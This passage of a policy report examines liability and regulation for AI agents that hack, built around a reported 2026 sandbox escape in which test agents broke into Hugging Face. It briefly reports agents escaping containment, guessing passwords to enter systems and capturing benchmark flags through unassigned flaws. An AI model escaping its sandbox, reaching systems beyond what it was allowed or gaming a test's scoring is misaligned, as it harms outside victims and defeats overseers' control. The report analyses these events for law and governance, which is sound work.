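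Executive Order 14409 leaves the question of intent open. The order, as published in the Federal Register, directs the Attorney General to prioritise cases against anyone who "utilizes AI to illegally access or damage a computer". This clearly covers a criminal who sends an agent to steal data. Whether it covers a developer whose agent escapes depends on whether the developer's conduct was illegal under the statute, which an executive order cannot change.

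*Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* (Sokhansanj, 2026) suggests that Congress may need to change the law. Congress could, for example, make it an offence to run an agent while consciously disregarding a substantial risk that it will break into other people's computers. The offence would cover a manager who ignores repeated alerts but not a researcher whose reasonable precautions fail. But fear of punishment could lead companies to hide failures, as Timothy Laseter, a professor at the University of Virginia's Darden School of Business, warns in *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (Buie-Moltz, 2026).

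### Negligence

Victims can sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but they must prove a violation, so they face the same problem of showing intent. They also can't use the act to sue over negligent software design. If an agent breaks into a system without being told to, the victim therefore has a better chance under state negligence law, which requires proof of carelessness rather than intent.

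Suppose a developer tests a hacking agent with its filters off. The agent escapes and breaks into a shipping company, which spends $3 million on repairs and loses $2 million in business. To win a negligence suit against the developer, the shipping company has to prove duty, breach, causation and damage.

A duty of care is easiest to establish when carelessness causes physical harm. Many US courts limit claims for purely financial loss. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), California's highest court denied compensation to businesses that lost income because of a leak at a nearby gas storage site but had no injuries or property damage. The shipping company could argue that the agent altered its computers and data, which is closer to property damage. That argument would be much weaker if the agent only copied files.

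A court can decide whether the developer breached its duty by comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it would probably have prevented, as Judge Learned Hand did in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Under this test, failing to install the $2 million monitoring system in the earlier example would be careless.

Developers can argue that turning off filters is normal in a hacking test. This is a good answer to the claim that the test itself was careless, but the developer still needs a secure place to run it. Following common practice is also not a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a court held the owner of two tugboats responsible for not fitting working radios, even though most of the industry had none.

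To prove causation, the shipping company has to show that the break-in would not have happened if the developer had been careful. It also has to identify the right agent, which *How to Count AIs*, a law article, argues will be unusually difficult because agents can copy themselves, split and merge, and one agent can run on several models. Free Systems' *The Agents are Escaping* predicts more trouble when an agent does not come from a major company.

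California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, stops defendants from escaping civil liability just by arguing that the AI acted autonomously. The victim still has to prove their case.

The victim's own carelessness can reduce the damages. If a court found the shipping company 20% at fault for using weak passwords, the company would typically recover $4 million of its $5 million loss, assuming the court allowed the whole claim. This rule could matter in cases like the Irregular tests, in which agents got into some systems by guessing passwords.

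### Published warnings and foreseeability

A developer is generally liable only for harm of a kind it should have foreseen, so each published incident makes the next victim's case easier. Calo told AFP that foreseeability "shouldn't be so hard" to prove now that attacks like the one on Hugging Face have begun. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued in *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* (2026) that the attack exposed a blind spot in AI policy.

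Voss argues that OpenAI had a published warning before the attack in the ExploitGym paper of 11 May, which OpenAI researchers co-wrote. In the paper's tests, GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags, but only 120 counted, because the model captured the other 90 using a different flaw from the assigned one. This is weaker evidence than Voss suggests. It shows that the model looked for unexpected routes to an answer, but those routes were still inside the test. OpenAI's internal alerts in May and June were much better warnings, because they concerned real escapes.

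The same paper reported a run of the tests with OpenAI's normal filters on. The filters stopped GPT-5.5 before it used any tools in 88.2% of cases, and in the rest it never got past reconnaissance. A victim could use this to show that OpenAI knew how much protection it was removing. That would strengthen the case that the sandbox and monitoring had to be good enough to replace the filters, though it would not make turning the filters off careless.

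Public statements by AI executives can help both sides in a negligence case. According to Hawthorne (2026), a lawyer writing for Law360, leaders of prominent AI companies have said that even the most sophisticated safeguards may not stop agents from taking unauthorised actions that harm others. A victim can cite such a statement as proof that the harm was foreseeable. The company can argue in its defence that reasonable care would not have prevented the harm.

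### Hugging Face's decision not to sue

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said on 31 July that the company would not take legal action "at this time", though he wanted a way to hold companies accountable for mistakes that lead to attacks.

The usual practical obstacles to a lawsuit were absent. According to Voss, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, pointed out that OpenAI had identified itself, had publicly described its decision to weaken the safeguards and had plenty of money. But OpenAI had also cooperated with the investigation and given Hugging Face access to its restricted security tools. Delangue said he strongly believed there was no malicious intent.

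The decision not to sue was reasonable for Hugging Face, but it left other victims without a ruling to rely on. The federal hacking law allows two years to bring a civil claim, so Hugging Face could still sue until about July 2028.

Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity over a shopping agent is further along. Perplexity's AI browser logged into customers' Amazon accounts with their permission but against Amazon's wishes. A judge granted Amazon a preliminary injunction in March 2026, but an appeals court put the injunction on hold while it considers the case. Alston & Bird notes that the judge applied ordinary computer-access law to an agent and gave weight to the allegation that access continued after Amazon revoked permission. However, Perplexity deliberately sent its agent to Amazon, so the case is a poor guide to how courts would treat break-ins that the developer did not want.

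### Strict liability, statutory duties and safe harbours

If a human employee of OpenAI had broken into Hugging Face to get better test results, OpenAI would have been liable, because employers are normally liable for wrongs that staff commit as part of their work. In Weil's example, a nightclub is liable for a bouncer who is too rough at the door but not for one who leaves his post to assault a romantic rival. OpenAI's agents resembled the first bouncer because they were pursuing a goal that OpenAI had set, but the rule does not apply to software.

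Strict liability would have a similar effect. A company would pay for the harm its agent caused, however careful it had been. Courts already apply this rule to activities such as blasting with dynamite, which *Your AI Breaks It?* (Weil) describes as uncommon and able to create large risks even when people take care. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) would add advanced AI, and suggests that the company hosting a model and the model's user could each be liable for the full loss. Under strict liability, a jury would not have to decide what counts as good sandbox design.

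Strict liability also gives a developer a reason to run fewer dangerous tests, because it must pay for the accidents they cause even if it was careful. Under negligence law, a careful developer pays nothing for those accidents, however many tests it runs.

Porcaro concedes that courts have traditionally applied this strict liability rule to activities that threaten physical harm, not data theft or financial loss. The rule is also harder to justify for common activities, and using AI is now common. Testing hacking agents with their filters off is uncommon, so legislators could make a stronger case for strict liability if they limited it to such tests.

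A statutory duty of care would still base liability on carelessness, but it would settle some of the doubts about negligence law. Congress could specify who owes the duty, whether financial losses count and whether victims can sue. Negotiators had still not agreed on what the duty in the Senate draft would require.

A safe harbour would protect companies from liability if they follow a set list of security practices. In the Harvard Gazette's *Time for government, business leaders to figure out AI cybersecurity regulation*, Robert Knake, a former White House cybersecurity official, proposed one for software makers in general. Companies would be liable for a bad outcome unless they had taken basic steps, such as using the latest secure version of an open-source package. James Mickens, a computer scientist at Harvard, replied that such a scheme would be hard to design because AI changes the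 threats companies face.

The Hugging Face attack illustrates the danger of basing a safe harbour on a short list of precautions. Agents escaped the sandbox in July through a previously unknown flaw, so OpenAI could have installed every available update and still lost control of them. A safe harbour based only on updates could have protected OpenAI even though its staff had let a test continue after an alert. A better list would also cover monitoring and the handling of alerts.

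| Rule | When the developer pays | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | When its carelessness caused the harm | Already exists | Purely financial losses may not count |
| Strict liability | Whenever its agent caused the harm | No dispute about reasonable care | Careful developers pay too |
| Statutory duty of care | When it falls short of the duty in the statute | Congress can settle who may sue and for what | Vague terms leave the hard questions to courts |
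| Safe harbour | When it has not followed the listed practices | Companies know what to do | A poor list protects careless companies |

### Losses larger than the company

All these rules weaken when the harm is catastrophic. A company worth $20 billion can pay at most $20 billion of a $100 billion loss, which leaves victims with at least $80 billion in losses. Its shareholders can lose their investment but normally do not have to pay the rest.

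This also weakens the incentive to be careful. If the company creates a 1% chance each year of a $100 billion disaster, the expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the company's own expected loss is at most $200 million. It would lose money by spending $500 million a year to remove the risk, although the public would gain twice that amount. Managers still have strong reasons to avoid bankruptcy, but those reasons are no stronger for a $100 billion disaster than for a $20 billion one.

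Lawsuits are also less likely when the harm is spread across many victims. In the earlier example of ransom attacks on 200,000 small firms, few firms would pay a lawyer and a computer expert to recover $6,000. A class action could combine their claims, but courts may be reluctant to allow one if the agents used different methods against different firms. Missing records would also make it hard to prove what caused the harm. If a loss of control were severe enough, there might be no working courts.

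Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026) describes Weil's proposal to hold developers strictly liable and require them to carry insurance that increases with their models' dangerous abilities. Courts would also award punitive damages for risks too large to insure. A developer whose agent caused a small accident could then pay extra for the disaster that the same conduct might have caused.

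Weil's approach makes sense because a company can pay for a near miss but not for a catastrophe. But the Constitution would limit it. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said punitive damages of ten or more times the victim's compensation would rarely be acceptable. So an accident that caused $1 million in harm would seldom lead to punitive damages of $10 million or more, even if it had nearly caused billions in losses.

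### What insurers can price

Compulsory insurance would make more money available to victims, but only if companies could buy it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) finds that most insurance for AI agents is "silent", meaning that older policies neither mention agents nor exclude them. Insurers may therefore owe money for risks they never priced, and some are now adding exclusions. The paper's lead author works for a company that underwrites AI risks and would benefit from a larger market, but insurers that sell silent coverage have little reason to welcome the warning.

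Silent coverage does little to prevent accidents, because a business pays the same premium whether its agent can only read a catalogue or can empty its bank account. An insurer that bases the premium on an agent's permissions, safeguards and test results gives its customers a reason to improve them. Insurers encouraged safety in a similar way in 1894, when they founded Underwriters Laboratories to deal with the new dangers of electricity.

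Insurers normally estimate future losses from past claims. That works badly for AI agents because the length of the tasks they can complete doubles about every four months, according to Trout and colleagues. At that rate, it grows 64-fold in two years, so claims from two years ago would involve much weaker agents. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers also use tests of current agents, much as some cyber insurers have experts try to break into a customer's network.

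Losses that happen together are harder to insure than independent ones. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance per year of a $1 million loss from its agent. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 claims a year and will almost never see more than 130, so $130 million is nearly always enough to cover them. But if every business uses the same model, and each year there is a 1% chance that a flaw in it affects them all, the insurer pays nothing in most years and $10 billion in a bad one. The average cost is $100 million a year in both cases. A shared flaw on a large scale is a realistic risk, since Trout and colleagues report that three companies supply the models for more than 80% of deployments.

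The paper predicts that insurers could offer coverage worth billions of dollars by 2030 if they cooperate on data, standards and tests. It recommends that they exclude, for now, losses caused by failures at the companies that supply the models. This would protect insurers from bankruptcy but leave their customers uninsured against some of the largest losses.

For catastrophes, Trout and colleagues suggest other sources of money:

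- an insurance fund owned by the frontier developers themselves;
- catastrophe bonds, whose investors earn interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens;
- a government backstop, which would pay for losses above a set amount.

Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, US nuclear reactor operators buy private insurance and must all contribute to a shared fund if a serious accident costs more than that insurance covers. A similar fund for AI would give developers a financial reason to check one another's safety, but it would have few members, and a single disaster could exhaust it. A government backstop would be larger, but it would weaken companies' financial reason to be careful unless the government charged riskier companies more.

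Trout and colleagues warn that a disaster with about $100 billion in direct damage could cost the economy several trillion dollars if insurers suddenly withdrew coverage. The collapse of terrorism insurance after the attacks of 11 September 2001 halted construction projects and grounded aircraft. According to a lawsuit described in *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026), Anthropic has told investors that a catastrophic AI incident might be too large for the whole insurance industry to underwrite.

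### The November 2026 lawsuit to halt frontier development

On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. The plaintiffs want the court to act before a disaster happens. According to Athrappully, they asked for an immediate order barring each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its current best.

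The suit relies on California's unfair competition law, Section 17200 of the state's Business and Professions Code. The plaintiffs argue that the companies violate state policy on safe AI development, create a public nuisance and interfere with other people's computers. They cite the companies' own warnings about catastrophic risk, and they invoke AB 316 to block the defence that the AI acted alone.

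Private plaintiffs can sue under this law only if they have lost money or property. The four groups say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the dangers of AI, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. This argument has a reasonable chance of succeeding, because California's highest court accepted a similar one from a doctors' association in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023).

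The order the plaintiffs want will be much harder to get. A judge would have to decide what makes one model "more capable" than another and then supervise five companies' research. California courts can refuse orders under this law that would involve them in complex policy questions better left to legislators. The companies can also point out that the legislature chose to make them publish safety plans rather than stop development. An order would not bind developers outside the suit, including those in China.

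Other suits seek narrower limits. Florida, which sued OpenAI in June over harm to ChatGPT users, asked the judge in September to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. That request was still pending in mid-November, according to the Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. A court could supervise Florida's proposal more easily than a complete halt, because outside experts could examine the models and report to the judge. After the request, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had added safeguards, but it did not say the lawsuit was the reason. In October, eight more states sued OpenAI, seeking financial penalties and a ban on self-improving models unless the company can ensure they are aligned with human values.

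## Why these laws go out of date, and how they can be updated

AI agents improve faster than legislatures can write laws about them. New York's RAISE Act will take effect almost 22 months after it was introduced, and by then agents will be able to finish far longer tasks than they could when it was drafted. Waiting for better evidence is risky because that evidence may come from a disaster. Legislators can instead act early and make the law easy to change, but this gives companies less certainty about the rules or gives unelected officials more power.

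### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, a government can steer it easily but cannot foresee most of the harm. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) quotes Collingridge on this stage: "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". Once the harm is obvious, people and businesses depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

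For example, a rule that every agent must have its own login would have been easy to follow in 2023, when few companies used agents, but hardly anyone would have seen the need for it. By 2026 the need was clear, but a business that had connected agents to its e-mail and payment systems through employees' accounts would have had to rebuild those connections to comply.

*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) distinguishes this dilemma from the "pacing problem", in which legal institutions cannot keep up with technological change. Faster lawmaking would ease the pacing problem, but legislators would still not know which harms to prevent.

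Collingridge thought the dilemma could be overcome, and favoured rules that adapt to new evidence. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) describes a related approach called anticipatory governance, in which officials use scenarios and trend analysis to prepare while they can still intervene. It presents the EU AI Act as an attempt at such "future-proof" regulation. But the act needed major changes before it became law. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, mainly for systems with a specific purpose. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models before adopting the act in 2024.

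### How far agents advance while a bill becomes law

One way to measure the problem is by the length of task an agent can finish. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's "50% time horizon" as the length of task the agent should complete half the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. METR runs each agent on more than a hundred software tasks, fits a curve to its successes and failures, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. GPT-5, a model from August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes.

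If the horizon doubles every d months, then over t months it grows by a factor of:

2^(t/d)

California's SB 53 was introduced on 7 January 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026, just under 12 months later. The RAISE Act was introduced on 5 March 2025 and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, almost 22 months later. If the time horizon of AI agents doubles every four months, it grows 8-fold in 12 months and about 45-fold in 22.

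Four months is at the fast end of the published estimates. In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023, compared with about seven months for 2019 to 2025. In February 2026, AISI estimated 4.7 months for hacking tasks, using a stricter standard of 80% reliability.

| Doubling time | Growth over 12 months (SB 53) | Growth over 22 months (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
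| 4 months (Trout and colleagues) | 8 times | 45 times |
| 131 days (METR, since 2023) | 7 times | 35 times |
| 4.7 months (AISI, hacking) | 6 times | 26 times |
| 7 months (METR, 2019 to 2025) | 3 times | 9 times |

These estimates can go out of date quickly too. AISI's previous figure, from November 2025, was eight months. Two models released after February, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did much better than its new trend predicted. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues wrote for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (20 November 2026) that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

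Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such tests overstate what agents can do at work, because they favour tidy tasks that a computer can grade. Data from OpenAI support this. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents completed 46% of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks in October 2026. That suggests a horizon of around three hours, far below the 16 hours at which METR's tests stop being reliable.

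But agents also improved rapidly in OpenAI's data. They completed 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks in March and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks in October, seven months later. Even if the length of tasks agents can complete doubles only every seven months, the RAISE Act will govern agents that can complete tasks about nine times as long as agents could when its sponsors introduced it.

The harm an agent does depends on its permissions, its user's aims and the target's defences, as well as on the length of the tasks it can complete. An agent that can complete tasks eight times as long does not therefore do eight times the harm. Danger can also rise suddenly as task length grows. If breaking into a network would take a human expert ten hours, an agent with a two-hour horizon will rarely manage it, but one with a 20-hour horizon often will.

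Some legal duties go out of date slowly, such as isolating a dangerous test from the internet, which makes sense whether the agent can do an hour's work or a week's. Rules that rely on fixed numbers or on assumptions about who can build a dangerous model go out of date much faster. AISI found that the best open-weight model it tested in 2026 trailed the leading closed models in hacking by four to seven months, down from six to ten months in 2025. A law that covers only the largest developers may therefore apply at first to nearly every developer whose models have a given hacking ability, but miss many of them within a year.

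Correcting these laws also takes time. The Hugging Face attack exposed gaps in California's reporting rules in July 2026. An ordinary bill passed in 2027 to fix them would take effect on 1 January 2028, almost 18 months after the attack. Legislators can make an urgent bill take effect immediately, but only with a two-thirds majority in each chamber.

### SB 1047 and the 2024 veto

The dispute over how early to act became prominent in the United States with SB 1047, a bill that California state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan before training, be able to shut a model down, and take reasonable care to prevent critical harm. Such harm included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.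 From January 2026, developers would also have needed a yearly outside audit.

The bill's supporters included Elon Musk and the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. OpenAI opposed it, as did the researchers Fei-Fei Li, Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng. Ng preferred narrower measures, including content rules to combat deepfake pornography and watermark AI-generated material. Critics also said the bill was vague and would favour the largest companies.

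In August 2024, Wiener removed a new state regulator and the penalty of perjury from the bill, partly in response to industry advice. The bill passed the Assembly 48 to 16 and the Senate 30 to 9, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He objected that it targeted models by size and could create a false sense of security, since smaller models might be just as dangerous. He also wanted rules that could adapt as the technology changed.

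Open-weight models have caught up quickly, which supports Newsom's point about size. But SB 53, which he signed a year later, kept the threshold of 10^26 operations and dropped the requirements for reasonable care, shutdown capability and outside audits.

SB 53 is also harder to update than SB 1047, the vetoed bill it replaced. SB 1047 would have let a state agency change the compute threshold by regulation from 2027. Under SB 53, the state's Department of Technology must review the main definitions every year, but it can only recommend that the legislature change them.

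If Governor Newsom had signed California's SB 1047, OpenAI would have needed an outside audit in 2026. The auditor might have asked about the sandbox that failed that summer, but an annual audit could easily have missed it.

### The case for waiting and the case for acting early

In 2024, most of the evidence that agents could cause a catastrophe came from forecasts and laboratory tests. Rules based on such evidence may require the wrong precautions. Executive Order 14409, for example, tied government tests to a model's release, but one of the models in the Hugging Face attack was an internal research model.

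Early rules can also protect large companies from competition. If complying with a law costs $5 million a year, that is 5% of revenue for a company that earns $100 million but only 0.05% for one that earns $10 billion. A strict duty to prevent misuse could harm open research by stopping developers from publishing model weights at all, since they cannot control what others do with them. Hugging Face relied on an open-weight model to investigate the July attack, so losing such models would harm security as well as science.

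The case for acting early is strongest when harm is irreversible. Nobody can recall a stolen model once copies have spread, and compensation cannot undo a death. Even when delay does not lead to disaster, it makes known risks more expensive to address, as *Architecture Without an Architect* (2026) notes in applying Collingridge's dilemma to AI.

Waiting also produces better evidence only if someone outside the companies can see it. Toner points out that the public learned of the Hugging Face attack through voluntary disclosures. Even companies that cooperate withhold some evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative about how much AI was speeding up the company's research, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers.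 That concern is reasonable, but such redactions mean that legislators who wait for public evidence may wait a long time.

The choice depends on how easily a law can change. Suppose a rule costs $100 million a year and has a 10% chance of preventing $2 billion in harm each year and a 90% chance of preventing none. After one year, everyone learns whether it works.

| Policy | Expected net benefit over ten years |
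|---|---|
| Adopt the rule now and keep it for ten years | $1 billion |
| Wait a year, then adopt it only if it works | $1.71 billion |
| Adopt it now and repeal it after a year if it does not work | $1.81 billion |

Adopting a rule early is better than waiting if legislators can easily repeal it, but worse if nobody can. The advantage of acting early grows when trying the rule is the only way to learn whether it works, as with a duty to report incidents. The advantage shrinks or disappears if companies build expensive systems to comply and legislators then hesitate to repeal the rule.

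### What the 2026 incidents changed

The break-ins of 2026 weakened the argument that autonomous hacking was too speculative to regulate. They also showed that early rules should focus on isolating tests, watching unreleased models and acting on alerts. They provided much less evidence about biological weapons or mass deaths, so they support narrow rules on hacking tests better than a general halt to AI development.

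Some companies have also changed their positions. OpenAI, which opposed SB 1047, now says AI labs should have to track and publicly report signs of recursive self-improvement.

Others still oppose new regulation. *Even After an AI Cyberattack* (Bolt, 2026), an article on the conservative site Townhall, reports that Hugging Face's Clément Delangue thinks existing cyber laws are probably enough to govern AI. His view deserves weight because his company was the victim. But the main federal hacking law requires intent, which is hard to prove when nobody ordered the attack.

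Thinkable Review's *Why We Must Tackle AI through Laws, not Bureaucratic Regulations* argues for liability over detailed regulation. Under its proposal, politicians would make the right people liable and let them solve the problem, rather than decide whether better training or better sandboxes would prevent break-ins. The paper also accepts that current hacking laws probably need changes. Liability law stays useful as agents improve because companies can change their precautions. But a company cannot pay for a disaster that costs more than the company is worth.

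### Five ways to keep a law current

Legislators can leave room for change in several ways, and most laws combine more than one.

| Tool | Working example | Speed | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad standard | US ban on unfair business practices | Covers new technology at once, but courts may take years to settle what it means | Companies cannot be sure what to do |
| Delegated rulemaking | The European Commission's power to change the AI Act's compute threshold | Months in the EU; often more than a year in the US | Less control by elected legislators |
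| Technical code | EU Code of Practice | About nine months to write | Unelected drafters; often voluntary |
| Review or expiry date | Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 | A fixed date | A useful law can lapse |
| Capability trigger | Executive Order 14409 | As soon as a model passes a test | Unreliable measurements |

Broad standards can cover dangers that legislators did not foresee. In 1938, Congress banned unfair and deceptive business practices. In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), an appeals court let the Federal Trade Commission use that ban against a hotel group with poor computer security. But in *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), another appeals court threw out an order requiring a medical laboratory to maintain reasonable security, because the order was too vague to enforce.

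Precise rules, such as compute thresholds, are easier to follow than broad duties but go out of date sooner. A law can combine the two by adding a few clear minimum requirements to a broad duty. For example, it could require developers to contain dangerous tests safely, and specify that running a hacking test with an unmonitored internet connection always breaks that rule.

**Delegated rulemaking** lets an agency fill in or revise a law's details. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can change the threshold of 10^25 operations through a "delegated act" if, for example, better algorithms make smaller models more capable. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents member states, then have three months to object, and can extend that by another three. This is much faster than passing a new law, and elected politicians can still block the change. But the power covers only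 the details the act lists, so the Commission could not use it to rewrite the definition of a serious incident, which fits hacking badly.

US agencies face tighter limits. A federal agency normally has to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and respond to the important ones, and companies can then challenge the final rule in court. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required clear authorisation from Congress before an agency could make certain decisions of vast economic and political significance. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), it ruled that courts should no longer defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. An agency would therefore struggle to create a licensing system for AI models under a statute that does not mention them.

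Congress can still delegate power if it does so clearly. The Supreme Court accepted in *Loper Bright* itself that a statute may give an agency discretion, and in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) it upheld a broad delegation because Congress had provided enough guidance. An AI law could let an agency raise or lower a compute threshold to cover models with a specified level of hacking ability.

**Technical codes** leave the details to experts. Work on the EU's Code of Practice began in September 2024 and finished in July 2025, about two months late. The experts can revise it without reopening the AI Act. However, voters did not choose them, and companies can refuse to sign it.

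Codes can also delay the laws that depend on them. In 2023, the Commission asked European standards bodies to write technical standards for high-risk AI systems by April 2025. They missed the deadline, so companies were due to face legal duties from August 2026 without an agreed way to show compliance. In November 2025, the Commission proposed the **Digital Omnibus on AI**, a set of amendments to the AI Act. It would link the start of the high-risk rules to when the standards were ready, with final deadlines in case the standards were late again. Parliament and the Council preferred fixed dates.

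The resulting law delayed the rules for systems in listed areas, such as hiring, from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028. The Omnibus did not postpone the main duties for general-purpose models. Legislators completed the change in less than nine months, before the original deadline, so the EU can amend even a large statute quickly when it has to, though here it did so to delay rules. If the length of task agents can finish doubles every four months, it will grow 16-fold during the 16-month delay for listed areas.

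**Review and expiry dates** force legislators to look at a law again. If they do nothing, a law with a review date stays in force, while a law with an expiry date ends. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies from antitrust liability when they share information about cyber threats, shows the danger of an expiry date. Congress let it lapse in the autumn of 2025, then revived it for a short time. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that objections to the federal cybersecurity agency, an issue largely separate from the value of sharing threat information, helped hold up a long-term renewal. For safety duties, a compulsory review is usually better because a deadlocked legislature would not end them by accident.

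**Capability triggers** impose a duty when a model reaches a certain ability, so legislators don't have to amend the law when a smaller or cheaper model becomes dangerous. But ability is hard to measure precisely. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours, according to Understanding AI. If a law applied to models with a horizon above 24 hours, a developer and a regulator could look at the same result and disagree about whether the law covered this model.

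Small changes in the analysis can also alter a model's measured horizon. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting one modelling mistake had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. A correction of that size would lower a score of 28 hours to 22.4, below the 24-hour trigger, even though the model had not changed. Tests also go out of date, so a law that names one test could become outdated sooner than a law that names a number of operations.

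According to Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI #197*, OpenAI has also suggested tracking perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, over successive generations of models. A computer can calculate perplexity without comparing the model with human experts, but good text prediction is only an indirect sign of hacking ability.

A workable trigger would let an agency choose and replace the tests, and would state who bears the risk when the results are uncertain. Inexpensive duties, such as closer monitoring, could begin when the upper end of the estimate passes the threshold, while more drastic measures, such as blocking a release, could require stronger evidence. Regular testing would also have to cover unreleased models. Toner proposes testing a company's best internal models, perhaps every quarter, with the tests now used before a public release.

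### The dispute over a three-year preemption

Preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, determines who may update the rules. Several attempts to preempt state AI laws have failed. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, and an attempt to add preemption to the annual defence bill also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

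Trump then tried to pressure the states directly. In December 2025, he signed Executive Order 14365, which told the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state AI laws within 90 days and created a task force to challenge state laws in court. The order also directed the department to withhold some broadband funding from states with "onerous" laws, as Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports. National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* describes the effort as incomplete, with the department's review stalled. An executive order cannot by itself cancel a state law, so lasting preemption would normally have to come from Congress.

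A narrower version, the discussion draft that Reps. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026, would stop states from enforcing laws that specifically regulate how developers build AI models, but would still let them regulate how people use AI. Trahan's office said that the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized" and that state attorneys general would keep the power to enforce the new federal standards. The preemption and the draft's transparency and audit duties would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them.

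Obernolte and Trahan's distinction between building and using AI would be hard to apply to agents. A rule on which passwords a business may give its purchasing agent clearly concerns use. But a rule on how a developer isolates a hacking test probably concerns development, even though the agent is already acting and can harm outsiders. The draft could therefore prevent states from responding to the kind of failure that became public a month later.

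Supporters of preemption say that differing state laws make compliance difficult. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association and wants one national standard, told a panel on 1 December 2026 that conflicting requirements are especially costly for smaller businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His example was that some laws require websites to check users' ages while others restrict the personal data needed to do so. The argument is weaker against the frontier laws, because the three states define catastrophic risk in almost the same way and exempt smaller companies from their heaviest duties.

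Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected in June that the draft would turn the minimum protection in state law into a federal maximum. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative from Utah, made a similar point at the December panel, saying "Three years is a lifetime in AI." In three years, the length of task agents can finish would grow 512-fold if it doubled every four months, or about 35-fold if it doubled every seven.

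States have also built on one another's laws quickly. Illinois signed its law less than ten months after California and added independent audits. Fiefia withdrew a Utah bill on safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protection earlier in 2026, but plans to reintroduce it. A three-year freeze would probably block further experiments like these.

The two sides are closer on catastrophic risk than on other AI issues. Fiefia accepts that the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines, but wants states to keep control over matters like deepfakes and fraud. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, told the same panel that Congress should match the strongest state protections. Federal law would then override a state rule only where the two directly conflicted. Companies would have a common minimum standard, although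 they would still have to follow any stricter state rules, and states could respond to new dangers.

At a discussion in May, Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a technology policy group, said that state laws already differ and that "the longer you wait, the harder it gets to do preemption" (Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026)). In December, Fiefia and Butler did not expect Congress to pass a comprehensive AI law within a year. Schruers expected some federal action but doubted that it would be comprehensive.
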